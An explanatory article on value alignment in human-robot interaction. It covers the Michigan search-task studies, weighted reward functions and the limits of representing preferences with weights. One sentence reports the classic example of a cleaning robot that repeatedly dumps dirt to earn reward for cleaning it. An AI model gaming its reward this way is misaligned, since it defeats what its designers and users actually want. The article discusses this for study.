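# Value alignment in human-robot interaction: when a robot shares a person's preference between conflicting goals

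## Robots, people and goals that conflict

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together. Value alignment is the extent to which a robot and the person it works with want the same things. Some researchers use the phrase more narrowly, to mean agreement on a trade-off. A person and a robot can both want a job done quickly and without injury, yet disagree about how much speed to give up for safety. In this research, a goal is to have more or less of something that matters to the person or the team, such as less injury or less time spent. Goals conflict when, in a given situation, the team can serve one better only by serving another worse.

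*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes a video-game-like task that researchers at the University of Michigan built around such a conflict. The study participant plays a soldier who moves through a town and searches one building after another for armed gunmen. Before the soldier enters a building, a drone scans it and reports the chance that a threat is inside. A robot adviser then recommends either sending in an armoured robot first or going straight in, and the participant chooses. Sending the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds. Going straight in takes no extra time, but a soldier who meets a gunman without protection loses 5 points of health. In the paper, "the robot" means the adviser; the armoured robot only goes where the soldier sends it.

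*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a companion chapter by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), describes the mission as covering 40 buildings in 25 minutes, with threats in 23 of them. A soldier who sent the armoured robot into every building would spend about ten of those minutes just deploying it, while one who never sent it would lose 115 points of health. Most people will want a balance between these extremes. The researchers told participants to finish quickly and keep the soldier from harm, but left them to decide how many seconds a point of health was worth.

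The robot also has an earlier estimate, which the soldier lacks, of how likely a threat is at each site. Bhat and Shi included it to give the human a reason to depend on the robot. As a side effect, when the robot advises going straight in and the soldier dislikes the advice, the soldier can't tell from the advice alone why the robot gave it. The robot may have good evidence that the building is empty, or it may give less weight to an injury than the soldier does.

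Bhat and colleagues name two real counterparts to the scenario. In SQUAD-X, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, people receive recommendations from robots in the air and on the ground. Shield AI's NOVA 2 uses small drones for surveillance and decision support. The researchers describe their task as a simplification of such settings, which usually involve more than two goals and more than two possible actions.

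A rehabilitation robot faces conflicting goals when it sets the level of exercise for a patient recovering from an injury, because harder exercise brings faster recovery but more pain. *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, a University of Michigan news article about the research, says that some patients would accept the pain to recover quickly, while others would rather take longer and hurt less. Both kinds of patient want to get well and dislike pain, so a robot that knew only this still wouldn't know what exercise to recommend. The Michigan team used rehabilitation only as an illustration. Its evidence about trust and performance comes from experiments on the search task, a game that represented injuries as points on a screen.

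### Reward, expected reward and policy

Engineers usually specify a robot's goals with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Researchers can often predict people's choices, too, by treating them as if they followed a reward function with some error. The word "agent" covers both the robot and the person, and a higher number means a better outcome for the agent whose function it is. In the search task, the number falls with every point of health lost and every second spent, but agents can differ in how much it falls for each.

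Outcomes are uncertain when the soldier has to choose, so the agent compares the expected rewards of the actions rather than picking the outcome with the highest number. An action's expected reward is the average of the rewards it might bring, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose the drone reports a 40 per cent chance of a gunman. A soldier who goes straight in then has a 0.4 probability of losing 5 points of health, an average loss of 2 points. Sending the armoured robot in first always takes 15 seconds. A cautious soldier who would spend up to 10 seconds to save one point of health values the 2 points at 20 seconds, so he sends the robot. A hurried soldier who would spend only 5 seconds per point values them at 10 seconds, so he walks straight in. (The two exchange rates are invented for the example; the 15 seconds and the 5 points belong to the Michigan task.) Neither soldier has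 made a mistake. They have the same information and the same goals, and each has picked the action with the higher expected reward given how he weighs health against time.

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The cautious soldier's policy is to send the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 30 per cent, because at that point they consider the expected injury exactly as bad as losing 15 seconds. The hurried soldier's threshold is 60 per cent. The Michigan robot's policy is more complicated than either because it also accounts for how its advice will affect the soldier's later willingness to listen. But its advice still depends on a reward function that weighs health against time.

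A robot can therefore calculate correctly and still give poor advice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in an essay for the website Edge that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He observed that researchers in artificial intelligence had treated the reward function as given from outside and had concentrated on maximising it. Better maximisation does not correct a function that differs from what the person wants. If a robot used the hurried soldier's exchange rate to advise the cautious soldier, it would still recommend the wrong thing at a 40 per cent threat, however good its drone became.

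### Doing the work and giving advice

What happens next depends on which of two roles the robot has, as Bhat and colleagues distinguish them. In the first, the robot does the work while a human supervisor watches and can interrupt if something looks wrong. Most earlier research on value alignment between people and robots assumed this arrangement, or a similar one in which the person first demonstrates the task. In the second, the robot recommends and the person decides. The robot has this second role in the search task, and also in rehabilitation insofar as the patient may refuse an exercise.

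If a working robot has the wrong trade-off between goals, it will do the wrong thing unless the supervisor catches the mistake in time. An advising robot with the wrong trade-off has no effect until the person takes its advice. The more likely harm is that the person stops taking the advice, even when the robot has useful information. An advising robot therefore needs a way to predict when the person will accept its advice. The Michigan team based that prediction on trust, by which it roughly means the person's willingness to rely on the robot. The more the person trusts the robot, the more likely they are to accept a recommendation.

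Bhat and colleagues point to a second difference from earlier work. In much of that work, researchers assume there is one true reward function, which the human knows and the robot has to discover. The search task has no true reward function. The soldier and the robot each have their own, and neither is the official standard for the mission. Researchers can therefore ask whether aligning the two helps, which earlier studies had mostly taken for granted. In the Michigan experiments, the answer depended on how much the robot knew about the person beforehand.

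### Where the phrase comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised the worry behind value alignment before it had that name. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that people who use a machine that acts too fast for anyone to step in had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of its examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner did want bottles, but the program left out the other things he wanted, for which he would gladly have given up some of the bottles.

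Wiener's warning only partly fits the search task. His machine is dangerous because nobody can interfere once it has started, whereas the soldier can overrule the robot at every door. But he also argued more generally that when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, poor results are to be expected if their communication about that purpose is incomplete. This applies to a soldier and a robot that have both been told to "be quick and stay safe", but not how much safety to give up for speed.

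The term "value alignment" came later. A contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, found it in a little-cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, and traced its present use to an essay Russell published in November 2014. The contributor thought it only plausible that Russell took the term from the earlier paper. This account is a forum user's reconstruction, not a scholarly history, but it agrees with the later record that Russell helped spread the term.

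Two years after the essay, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), including Russell, gave the value alignment problem a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which opens with Wiener's sentence. They defined the problem as a game between a human and a robot in which the human's reward function determines the reward of both, but the robot does not know that function at the start. To show how an innocent-looking reward function can go wrong, they borrowed the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. They also called making the right trade-offs crucial for self-driving cars, personal assistants and human-robot interaction generally.

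### A broad phrase and a narrow one

Since then, the phrase has spread well beyond robots and reward functions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, has a principle called "Value Alignment", under which designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems stay in line with human values for as long as the systems run. "Human values" here seems to include morality, and perhaps whole ways of life.

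Russell has objected to part of this reading. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Gardels reprinted in *Human-Compatible AI* for the magazine Noema, he blamed an unlucky clash between two senses of the word "value". In everyday speech, values are what people turn to in a moral dilemma. In economics and artificial intelligence, value is close to utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell meant the technical sense, and he thought it better to speak of human preferences. The search task supports his view, since a soldier who would rather wait 15 seconds than risk a bullet has a preference that need not be a moral value.

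*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the computer science literature up to November 2023 and shows how far uses of the term "value alignment" have diverged. A database search returned 734 papers. Screening cut these to 128, and the reference lists of those papers supplied another 44, for a total of 172. One reader labelled passages by topic in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, then did the same for the full text of 85. The team grouped the labels into six themes, including teamwork between humans and artificial agents. By the team's count, papers began to appear in larger numbers around 2015, soon after Russell's essay.

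McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers agree on value alignment at a high level but disagree on how to define it. Some define it as the coordination of objective functions, an approach the reviewers trace to the 2016 paper. Others state a broad aim without saying how to reach it, write about the fit between values and social norms, or give no definition. The reviewers favoured papers that tried to define the term when selecting their sample, so loose usage is probably more common in the wider literature.

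The reviewers also found authors using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and proposed a way to distinguish them. Values are the most general and abstract, goals are what values become in a particular context, and preferences are priorities among options, outcomes, goals or values. The Michigan papers also mix these terms. Bhat and Shi write of aligning "values/goals", and Bhat and colleagues describe value alignment as a degree of "goal alignment" within a task. But the soldier and the robot have the same two goals throughout, so the reviewers' term for what they may or may not share would be "preference".

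McKinlay and colleagues' own definition is very broad. They treat value alignment as a continuing process between humans and autonomous agents that has to express abstract values and put them into practice in many contexts, cope with the cognitive limits of both sides, and balance the ethical and political demands of groups whose values conflict. This breadth suits a field that includes governing the machines of whole societies, but alignment in this sense would be hard to measure in a laboratory with one student, one robot and 40 buildings.

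The Michigan research uses "value alignment" in a much narrower sense. X. Jessie Yang, the engineer who was last author on the experiments, explained it to the University of Michigan in 2024 as "an agent's preference for achieving conflicting objectives". That phrase describes what has to match, and the rest of her sentence refers to alignment between humans and robots. Value alignment in this sense is therefore the degree to which a robot and a person share a preference between conflicting goals, whether or not that preference is wise. If a soldier and a robot would both take no more than 5 seconds to save a point of health, they are perfectly aligned, even if an army doctor would think them both reckless.

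## Sharing a goal and sharing a preference between goals

Two agents share a goal when both count the same outcomes as good or bad. In the search task, the soldier and the robot both count injury and time spent as losses, so they share both goals even if they weigh them differently. They share a preference between the goals only if they also rank outcomes the same way when the goals conflict, for example when one outcome involves less injury and the other takes less time.

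Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with a group of friends choosing a holiday. The friends all want a low price, a hotel near the beach, many hours of sun and plenty of museums within 20 kilometres. They will go on the same trip, so they will get the same price, beach, sun and museums, but each may value that trip differently, which is why the decision may be hard. In the survey's terms, the friends have a "team reward", because they all get the same list of results, and "individual utilities", because each has their own rule for turning that list into a single number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the same classification. The friends share their goals because they all think, for example, that more sun is better. They would share a preference between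 these goals if their rules ranked every possible holiday in the same order.

### The weighted reward function

The Michigan researchers wrote each agent's rule for the search task as a weighted sum. For the soldier or the robot, the reward at one building is:

reward = −(health weight × health loss) − (time weight × time loss)

The minus signs express the shared goals by making both losses bad for both agents, and the weights express each agent's preference between those goals. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the two sum to 1, so the robot estimates only the soldier's health weight and subtracts it from 1 to get the time weight. For example, a health weight of 0.8 implies a time weight of 0.2. Weighted sums like this are common in research on conflicting goals, but they can't represent some preferences, such as a refusal to let health fall below a fixed level.

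The meaning of a weight depends on the scale of the losses, so two agents' weights can be compared only when both apply to losses measured in the same units. Before testing people, Bhat and colleagues ran a computer simulation of the task in which meeting a threat unprotected meant losing 10 units of health and deploying the armoured robot meant losing 10 units of time. On that scale, an agent with a health weight of 0.5 finds an injury as bad as a deployment. The cautious soldier who would spend up to 10 seconds to save a point of health has a health weight of about 0.77 on the simulation's scale. If the weights multiply points and seconds directly, the same preference gives him a health weight of about 0.91.

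### When to send the armoured robot

The simulation's costs imply a rule for when an agent should deploy the armoured robot. (The rule and the examples below are arithmetic on those costs, not results from the chapter.) Let w be the agent's health weight and p the probability of a threat. Going straight in brings an expected loss of w × 10 × p. Deploying brings a certain loss of (1 − w) × 10. Deploying is therefore the better choice when w × p is greater than 1 − w, which means when:

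p > (1 − w) / w

A person with a health weight of 0.8 should deploy the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is above 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. A robot adviser with a health weight of 0.6 should recommend deploying it only above 0.4/0.6, or about 67 per cent. Suppose the drone reports a 40 per cent chance. For the person, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 × 0.4 = 3.2 from going straight in and 2 from deploying, so the person wants to deploy. For the adviser, the expected loss is 0.6 × 10 × 0.4 = 2.4 from going straight in and 4 from deploying, so it advises against deploying.

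Both would go straight in at a 10 per cent threat and deploy at 80 per cent. They disagree about every building whose threat level falls between their thresholds, even though their goals are identical.

| Health weight | Deploys when the chance of a threat is above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.5 or less | never |

At a weight of 0.5 the threshold reaches 100 per cent, so even when a threat is certain, the agent is only indifferent. Below 0.5 an agent always does better by going straight in. This fits Bhat and colleagues' simulation, in which a robot with a health weight of 0.5 always expected more reward from not using the armoured robot. An agent with a weight of 0.3 still has the goal of avoiding injury and would choose the safer of two options that took the same time, but nothing in this task is dangerous enough to make it wait.

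The threshold applies to one building considered alone. The Michigan robot also plans for later trust, so it may depart from the threshold early in the mission, but at the last building it chooses based on the immediate expected reward.

### What shared goals settle

Agents with very different weights can still agree about a lot. One outcome "Pareto-dominates" another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. At an empty building, going straight in dominates deploying, because nobody gets hurt either way and the soldier saves 15 seconds. Any two agents who want less injury and less delay will agree on that afterwards. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that agents with a team reward always agree on which options are dominated. Their preferences can differ over the remaining options. If there is a gunman inside, the soldier gets hurt by going in unprotected and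 loses time by deploying, so neither outcome dominates.

Sharing a preference also requires agreeing on more than one comparison. The person, with a weight of 0.8 on health, and the robot, with 0.6, both consider one injury worse than one deployment. But the person would accept two deployments to prevent one injury, because the deployments count as a loss of 4 and the injury as 8. The robot would not, because it counts the deployments as 8 and the injury as 6. An exact comparison has to cover all the amounts of health and time a team might lose over a mission, as well as gambles between them. If both agents use weighted sums on the same scale, only equal weights guarantee that all their rankings match.

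Agents that give their goals the same weights can still disagree if they count different losses. Rădulescu and colleagues describe two commuters who can each go by taxi or train, and who split the taxi fare if they ride together. If both weigh money against time in the same way, but each counts only their own money and time, they could still quarrel over the fare, since each would rather the other paid it. The survey therefore classes agents with separate rewards as having individual utilities, even when they weigh those rewards in the same way. The search task avoids this problem because both reward functions include the soldier's health and the team's time, and the robot has no losses of its own.

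### Plans, beliefs and orders

People and robots can agree on a plan without sharing a preference between goals. Rădulescu and colleagues describe how agents with different utilities can settle on a joint policy, either by negotiating a binding deal or by looking for a policy that none of them would gain by abandoning. The friends may end up at the same hotel even though half of them wanted to go somewhere else. In the search task, a soldier who follows every recommendation may do so only because he trusts the robot's information.

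Agents can also share a preference and disagree about the facts. Suppose the soldier and the robot both have a health weight of 0.8, so both would deploy if the chance of a threat were above 25 per cent. The drone reports a 40 per cent chance, but the robot combines this with its earlier estimate and arrives at 15 per cent. (The probabilities are invented.) The robot therefore advises going straight in, while the soldier, relying on the drone alone, would deploy. Showing the soldier the robot's evidence would resolve this disagreement if he believed it, but it would not resolve one caused by different weights.

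*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) treats values as one part of a shared "team mental model", along with goals and the current state of the task. The paper adds that teammates doing more complicated work may also need to agree about what each of them can do, what their actions will lead to and who is responsible for what. Value alignment in the narrow sense does not cover these.

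Obedience differs from sharing a preference because an obedient robot follows an order whether or not the order serves the person's own preference. If the soldier with a health weight of 0.8 panicked and ordered a working robot to lead him straight into a building with a 60 per cent threat, an obedient robot would do it, while a robot that shared his usual preference would have a reason to object. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows literal orders. But this advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person, and the paper also examines how performance gets worse when the robot is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are. It suggests that robots should decide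 intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

### Other meanings of "goal alignment"

Bhat and colleagues use "goal alignment" to mean agreement on the weights. Other authors use this or similar phrases to mean quite different things, often because they have a different idea of what a goal is.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines a goal as a set of facts that must be true when the robot has finished. In its example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, expecting good tea leaves but not mentioning them. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard, so it achieves the stated goal but not what the user wanted. The paper calls a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions would let the robot achieve it without achieving what the person really wanted. Under this definition, a goal is either aligned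 or misaligned. The user in the example has left out part of the goal, rather than giving up tea quality for something else. Mechergui and Sreedharan think the underlying cause is often a false belief about the robot, which means that the user's model of the task differs from the robot's.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) treats goals as separate targets that a team completes one after another. The person and the robot share the aim of completing them all, but a good robot teammate works on a different target from the one the person is pursuing at that moment.

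A third usage of "alignment" concerns private goals. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) describes pairs of simulated agents with both shared and private targets. The model multiplies each agent's private targets by 1 − γ, where γ is the degree of alignment. At γ = 0 an agent gives private and shared targets equal weight, and at γ = 1 the private ones have no weight. The soldier and the robot in the search task have no private targets, so they would count as fully aligned on this measure even if their health weights were 0.9 and 0.1.

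*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to distinguishing a shared goal from a shared preference between goals. It separates goals, legal principles and values. In its bomb disposal example, the goal is to defuse the bomb, and a legal principle may require the team to do so without loss of life. Values guide the team where the law doesn't settle what to do. For example, the team might accept defusing the bomb at the cost of a life if that saves many others, or accept a loss as long as it can continue its mission. The paper describes values as trade-offs that influence which goal a team chooses and what outcome it accepts in a given situation.

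They argue that people and robots can align on goals and legal principles, but doubt that anyone can codify social values clearly enough for a robot to act on them. They think people should continue to decide which goals take priority in a particular situation. If they are right, a robot can share a person's goals more easily than it can share the person's preference between them. Their case rests on argument, since the experiment in their paper is only proposed. The Michigan work doesn't refute them, because one weight in a game is much easier to write down than the worth of a human life. Agreement on such a weight also doesn't make a robot aligned in the moral sense. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question the assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

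### True weights and personal weights

Even researchers who use "value alignment" to mean agreement on weights can use it in two senses, depending on whether the task has a correct set of weights. The game that Yuan and colleagues built has a correct set. A human commander works with three robot scouts, which have to find a safe path across an unknown map. The team has four goals: to arrive quickly, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. The researchers assigned each commander a percentage weight for every goal, summing to 100, and did not tell the scouts the weights. Some commanders received one dominant goal and others two equally important ones. One set gave weight to every goal except collecting resources.

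These weights defined the commander's mission, so a participant who enjoyed collecting gold still had to treat it as worthless if the assigned weights gave it no value. Scouts that gave gold a high weight were then wrong, and the commander's feedback could correct them. The scouts become aligned as their estimate of the weights approaches the assigned ones. Yuan and colleagues also wanted the commander to learn which weights the scouts were using. Both sides are fully aligned when both estimates have converged on the true weights. The 2016 game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also has a correct answer, which is the human's reward function.

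In the search task, the person has what Bhat and colleagues call a "personal" reward function and the robot has a "designer-set" one, but there is no correct weight to compare them with. Alignment here means that the person's weight and the robot's are close to each other. If an officer had ordered the soldier to treat an injury as four times as bad as a deployment, the correct weight on injury would have been 0.8, and a robot using 0.6 would have been wrong.

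The robot can still be wrong about the person's weight, but in the search task, learning that weight and adopting it are separate steps. One of the robots the Michigan team tested learned each participant's weights and used them to predict whether the participant would accept its advice. It kept basing that advice on its own weights, so it could have known the participant's preference perfectly without sharing it. Yuan and colleagues had less need for this distinction because their scouts always acted on their latest estimate of the commander's weights.

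Without true weights, it is also harder to say which human-robot team did better. The Michigan team scored each mission by adding the percentages of health and time left, weighted by the preference the participant had marked on a slider beforehand. Suppose, in an invented example, that one mission ends with 80 per cent of health and 10 per cent of time left, and another with 60 and 50 per cent. Under this formula, a participant with a health weight of 0.8 did better in the first mission, by 66 to 58, while one with a health weight of 0.6 did better in the second, by 56 to 52. The scoring therefore treats the participant's preference as the standard, even though the mission itself has no true weights.

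The two settings also differ in whether the person could adapt instead of the robot. If a commander in the scouts' game gave up the assigned weights and adopted the scouts' mistaken ones, the team would agree but fail at its mission. In the search task, a soldier who adopted the robot's weight would be just as aligned with it as if the robot had adopted his, although only the robot adapted in the experiments. People do sometimes adapt to a robot. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants guided a robot towards one of several possible goals, and the researchers had fixed which was best. When the person and the robot could both adapt, 9 of 16 participants guided it to the best goal in the final trial, although they had first preferred another. When only the robot adapted, just 2 of 17 changed goals at all. The participants who switched changed what they did,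 but they may have given way to the robot without coming to prefer its goal.

Both settings have only one human whose weights matter. In assistive care there may be two, since Civit, a robotics researcher in Barcelona, points out that a caregiver and the person receiving care can want different things from the same robot. The robot then can't align with both by copying either one's weights. Rădulescu and colleagues describe another option, in which a designer chooses a rule for combining a group's different utilities, for example to make the outcome fair. The robot would then have a single standard to follow, but possibly one that neither the patient nor the caregiver shares.

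## What a set of weights leaves out

A single health weight sets a fixed exchange rate between injury and time. It implies that a soldier who would spend 10 seconds to save the first point of health would also spend 10 seconds to save the fiftieth, and would treat a certain loss of 2 points the same as a gamble that loses 2 points on average. People's preferences may not be so regular. A better formula can account for some departures from this pattern, but others cast doubt on whether the person has an exchange rate at all.

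### A wish for balance

Suppose a team scores three plans from 0 to 10 on speed and safety. The fast plan scores (10, 0), the safe plan (0, 10) and a middling plan (4, 4). Many people would take the middling plan, because each of the others fails completely on one goal. No set of weights leads to that choice. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the fast plan is worth 10w, the safe plan 10(1 − w), and the middling plan always 4. Whatever w is, either the fast plan or the safe plan is worth at least 5. Yet a person who picks the middling plan has not overlooked one that is better on both goals, since the fast plan is less safe and the safe plan is slower.

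An agent with fixed weights can still choose a compromise. If the middling plan scored (6, 6), an agent with any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would choose it. A soldier with a health weight of 0.8 also compromises in the search task, by deploying the armoured robot at the more dangerous buildings and walking into the rest. Weights can't account for choosing a compromise when a coin toss between the extremes would do better on average. Here the coin toss has an expected score of 5 on each goal.

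The usual reply is to replace the weighted sum with a non-linear reward function. If the robot multiplies the two scores, the extreme plans get 0 and the middling plan gets 16. But for a coin toss between the extreme plans, the product of the average scores is 25, while the average of the products is 0. The designer therefore needs to know whether the person wants balance on every mission or only over many missions, a question that never arises with a weighted sum.

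Planning also becomes harder. With a weighted sum, a robot can add up the rewards at each of the 40 buildings. If a third injury matters more than the first, the reward at one building depends on what happened at the earlier ones, so the robot has to keep track of the damage. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out more generally that step-by-step rewards work only if the robot's description of the present contains everything relevant from the past, and that without careful engineering, such rewards can't easily express a wish to keep a promise.

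### Limits that no gain can offset

A rehabilitation patient may insist that her pain never go above 7 on a ten-point scale. A weighted sum can't represent this limit. If her weights make one point of pain as bad as three days' delay in recovery, a robot using them will push her from 7 to 9 whenever that saves more than six days. A higher weight on pain only increases the number of days the robot must save before it exceeds her limit. When the possible gains are small, a very high weight produces the same choices as a true limit, but the choices differ once a gain is large enough to outweigh the pain.

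Engineers can instead impose a constraint, so that the robot picks the best exercise among those that keep pain at 7 or below. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this alongside lexicographic ordering, in which one goal matters infinitely more than another. That ordering would serve the patient badly, because a robot that put reducing pain first would minimize it before considering recovery, and would probably recommend no exercise. With the constraint, she can still trade pain against recovery up to her limit.

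Moral rights have a similar structure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes them as claims that can't simply be added up with everyone else's gains, and he suspects that a system built to maximise a number will not respect them reliably. Constrained optimisation seems the most promising approach to him, but designers have to specify the constraints fully in advance, and the resulting systems tend to respect them only approximately.

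The approximation matters to the patient because nobody can predict exactly how much an exercise will hurt. If the robot may not take any risk of exceeding 7, it can recommend almost nothing. Someone must replace her "never" with a weaker rule, such as "in no more than one session out of a hundred".

Her past choices may not show the robot where the limit is, either. If she has always stopped at 5, her record fits a limit of 6, a limit of 9 or no limit. Gabriel raises the same difficulty about emergencies, arguing that behaviour gives reliable information only about the choices people actually face. The robot would do better to ask, because most patients can state a pain limit in a sentence and check later whether the robot kept to it, both of which would be harder with a weight.

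### Importance and exchange rates

With health measured in points and time in seconds, the cautious soldier's health weight was about 0.91. If the researchers record time in minutes instead, the weight drops to about 0.14, because the 10 seconds he would spend per point become a sixth of a minute. His choices stay the same. The weight is an exchange rate that depends on the units, so 0.14 does not mean that he thinks health is unimportant.

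A problem with asking people for their weights directly is that a participant who moves a slider towards "health" may mean that health matters more than time in life, without thinking about how many seconds a point is worth in the game.

Researchers can express losses of health and time as percentages of what the soldier started with, as the Michigan team did when it scored missions. But one per cent of a 25-minute mission is 15 seconds, and one per cent of a 50-minute mission is 30. A robot with a health weight of 0.8 would therefore take up to 60 seconds to save one per cent of health in the short mission and up to 120 in the long one. If the soldier would wait the same number of seconds in both, a robot that shares his preference in the short mission won't share it in the long one, although neither of them has changed. Asking "how many seconds would you wait to save one point of health?"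 avoids this problem, but people may find that harder than setting a slider.

### Disliking injury and disliking gambles

The Michigan studies call a person with a high health weight "risk-averse", but in economics the term usually describes someone who prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. For example, losing 2 points of health for certain and having a 40 per cent chance of losing 5 have the same average loss of 2 points. Someone who dislikes gambles takes the certain loss, whereas an agent that uses a weighted sum is indifferent between the two, whatever its health weight.

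The search task mixes how much a soldier values health with how much he dislikes uncertainty, because the armoured robot offers both safety and certainty. Two soldiers might both deploy it whenever the chance of a threat is above 30 per cent. The first would give 10 seconds for a point of health. The second would give only 5 seconds to avoid a certain loss of a point, but deploys the robot just as often because he hates uncertainty. A robot that learned from their choices would assign both the same health weight. If they had to choose between a certain loss of 5 points and a 40-second wait, the first soldier would wait, since 5 points are worth 50 seconds to him. The second would take the injury, since 5 points are worth only 25 seconds to him.

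A curved reward function can represent a dislike of gambles. If the robot squares each loss of health, a certain loss of 2 counts as 4, while a 40% chance of losing 5 counts as 0.4 × 25 = 10. But to estimate the curve, the robot needs choices with different amounts at stake. In the search task the stakes are the same at every building, so the robot can't use choices at single buildings to separate the effect of the curve from that of the weight on health.

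Even a curve assumes that people treat probabilities correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people misjudge high and low probabilities and are swayed by how a choice is framed. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people choose, describes such behaviour better than the standard theory. If a soldier reacts to a 5 per cent threat as though it were 30 per cent, a robot that doesn't account for this will conclude that he values his health very highly, when he may only have misjudged the danger.

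### Goals with no settled exchange rate

A better formula can handle balance, limits and gambles, but no formula that outputs a single number can handle the cases the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes in *Hard Choices*. If a treatment leaves you to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, you might judge that neither is less painful. Shortening the headache a little would clearly make it better, but you might still not judge it better than the week of severe pain.

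If the original options had been equally painful, any improvement to one should have made you prefer it. It didn't, so they weren't equally painful. A reward function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no choice of weights or curves will reproduce your judgements.

Philosophers distinguish incommensurability from incomparability. Two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both, but they may still be easy to rank. Chang observes, for example, that a lifetime achievement contributes more to a good life than an apple pie. Incomparability is more serious, because the options can't be ranked against each other at all. Chang believes that in many hard choices the options are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

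The most natural objection is that you don't know which pain is worse, and that a clever enough robot could find out for you. Chang replies that your own judgement has authority on questions such as which of two things hurts more, give or take a margin of error. If the improvement seems to fall within that margin, we can make it larger. This reply is strong for present sensations but weaker for a year-long headache you have only imagined, which you could easily misjudge.

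A more practical response is to use a range for the exchange rate. Suppose the rehabilitation patient would want between 2 and 4 days off her recovery for each extra point of pain. A hard programme that brings 3 more points of pain than a gentle one is then clearly better if it saves her more than 12 days, and clearly worse if it saves fewer than 6. If it saves 10 days, neither programme is clearly better, and saving an eleventh day doesn't change that. This reproduces the pattern in Chang's example without assuming that pain and time can never be compared.

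A range may not accurately describe how a person's goals compare. Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares her view with the philosopher Derek Parfit's related idea of imprecise comparability. Both give up the assumption that units can always measure how far apart two ranked things are, but Chang also gives up the assumption that "better", "worse" and "equal" cover every way of ranking them.

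Experiments suggest that the phenomenon is real, whatever its explanation. Chang cites work by Messerli and Reuter indicating that people make the kind of judgements her argument relies on. Li reports that in two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the same experiments as evidence of incomplete preferences, while Li connects the result with uncertainty. Inconsistent choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

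The explanation matters for what a robot should do. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on decision-making machines, Chang argues that a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain or when options are incomparable. When options are on a par, it should recognise this and involve the person instead. A robot that only advises could do this by showing both losses and making no recommendation. A robot that does the work itself would have to stop and ask, which takes up time on a mission where time matters.

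### What richer models cost

With two goals and fixed weights, the robot has one number to learn. A pain limit adds another, and so does each curve whose shape takes one number to describe. If the exchange rate is a range, the robot has to learn two rates instead of one. To learn more numbers, it needs to see the person make more choices, or at least more varied ones.

A robot cannot learn a person's preferences if its designers allow every possible reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The purchases fit a preference for apples, but they also fit an absurd function that gives a reward of 1 to exactly that sequence and nothing to any other. Only an assumption about what people's preferences are like can rule that function out. The weighted sum is one such assumption, and a robot can learn the weights from a few dozen decisions because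 the form is rigid.

Designers can also keep the weighted sum and add features. In the example of the three plans, the robot could subtract a fifth of the gap between a plan's speed and safety scores from its weighted sum. With equal weights, each extreme plan falls from 5 to 3, and the middling plan wins because it stays at 4. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the designer has to think of the feature, and the person has to make sense of a penalty on imbalance, which isn't a goal anyone sets out to achieve. Some considerations can't simply be read off as features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating what the other person is trying to do and whether the action advanced it.

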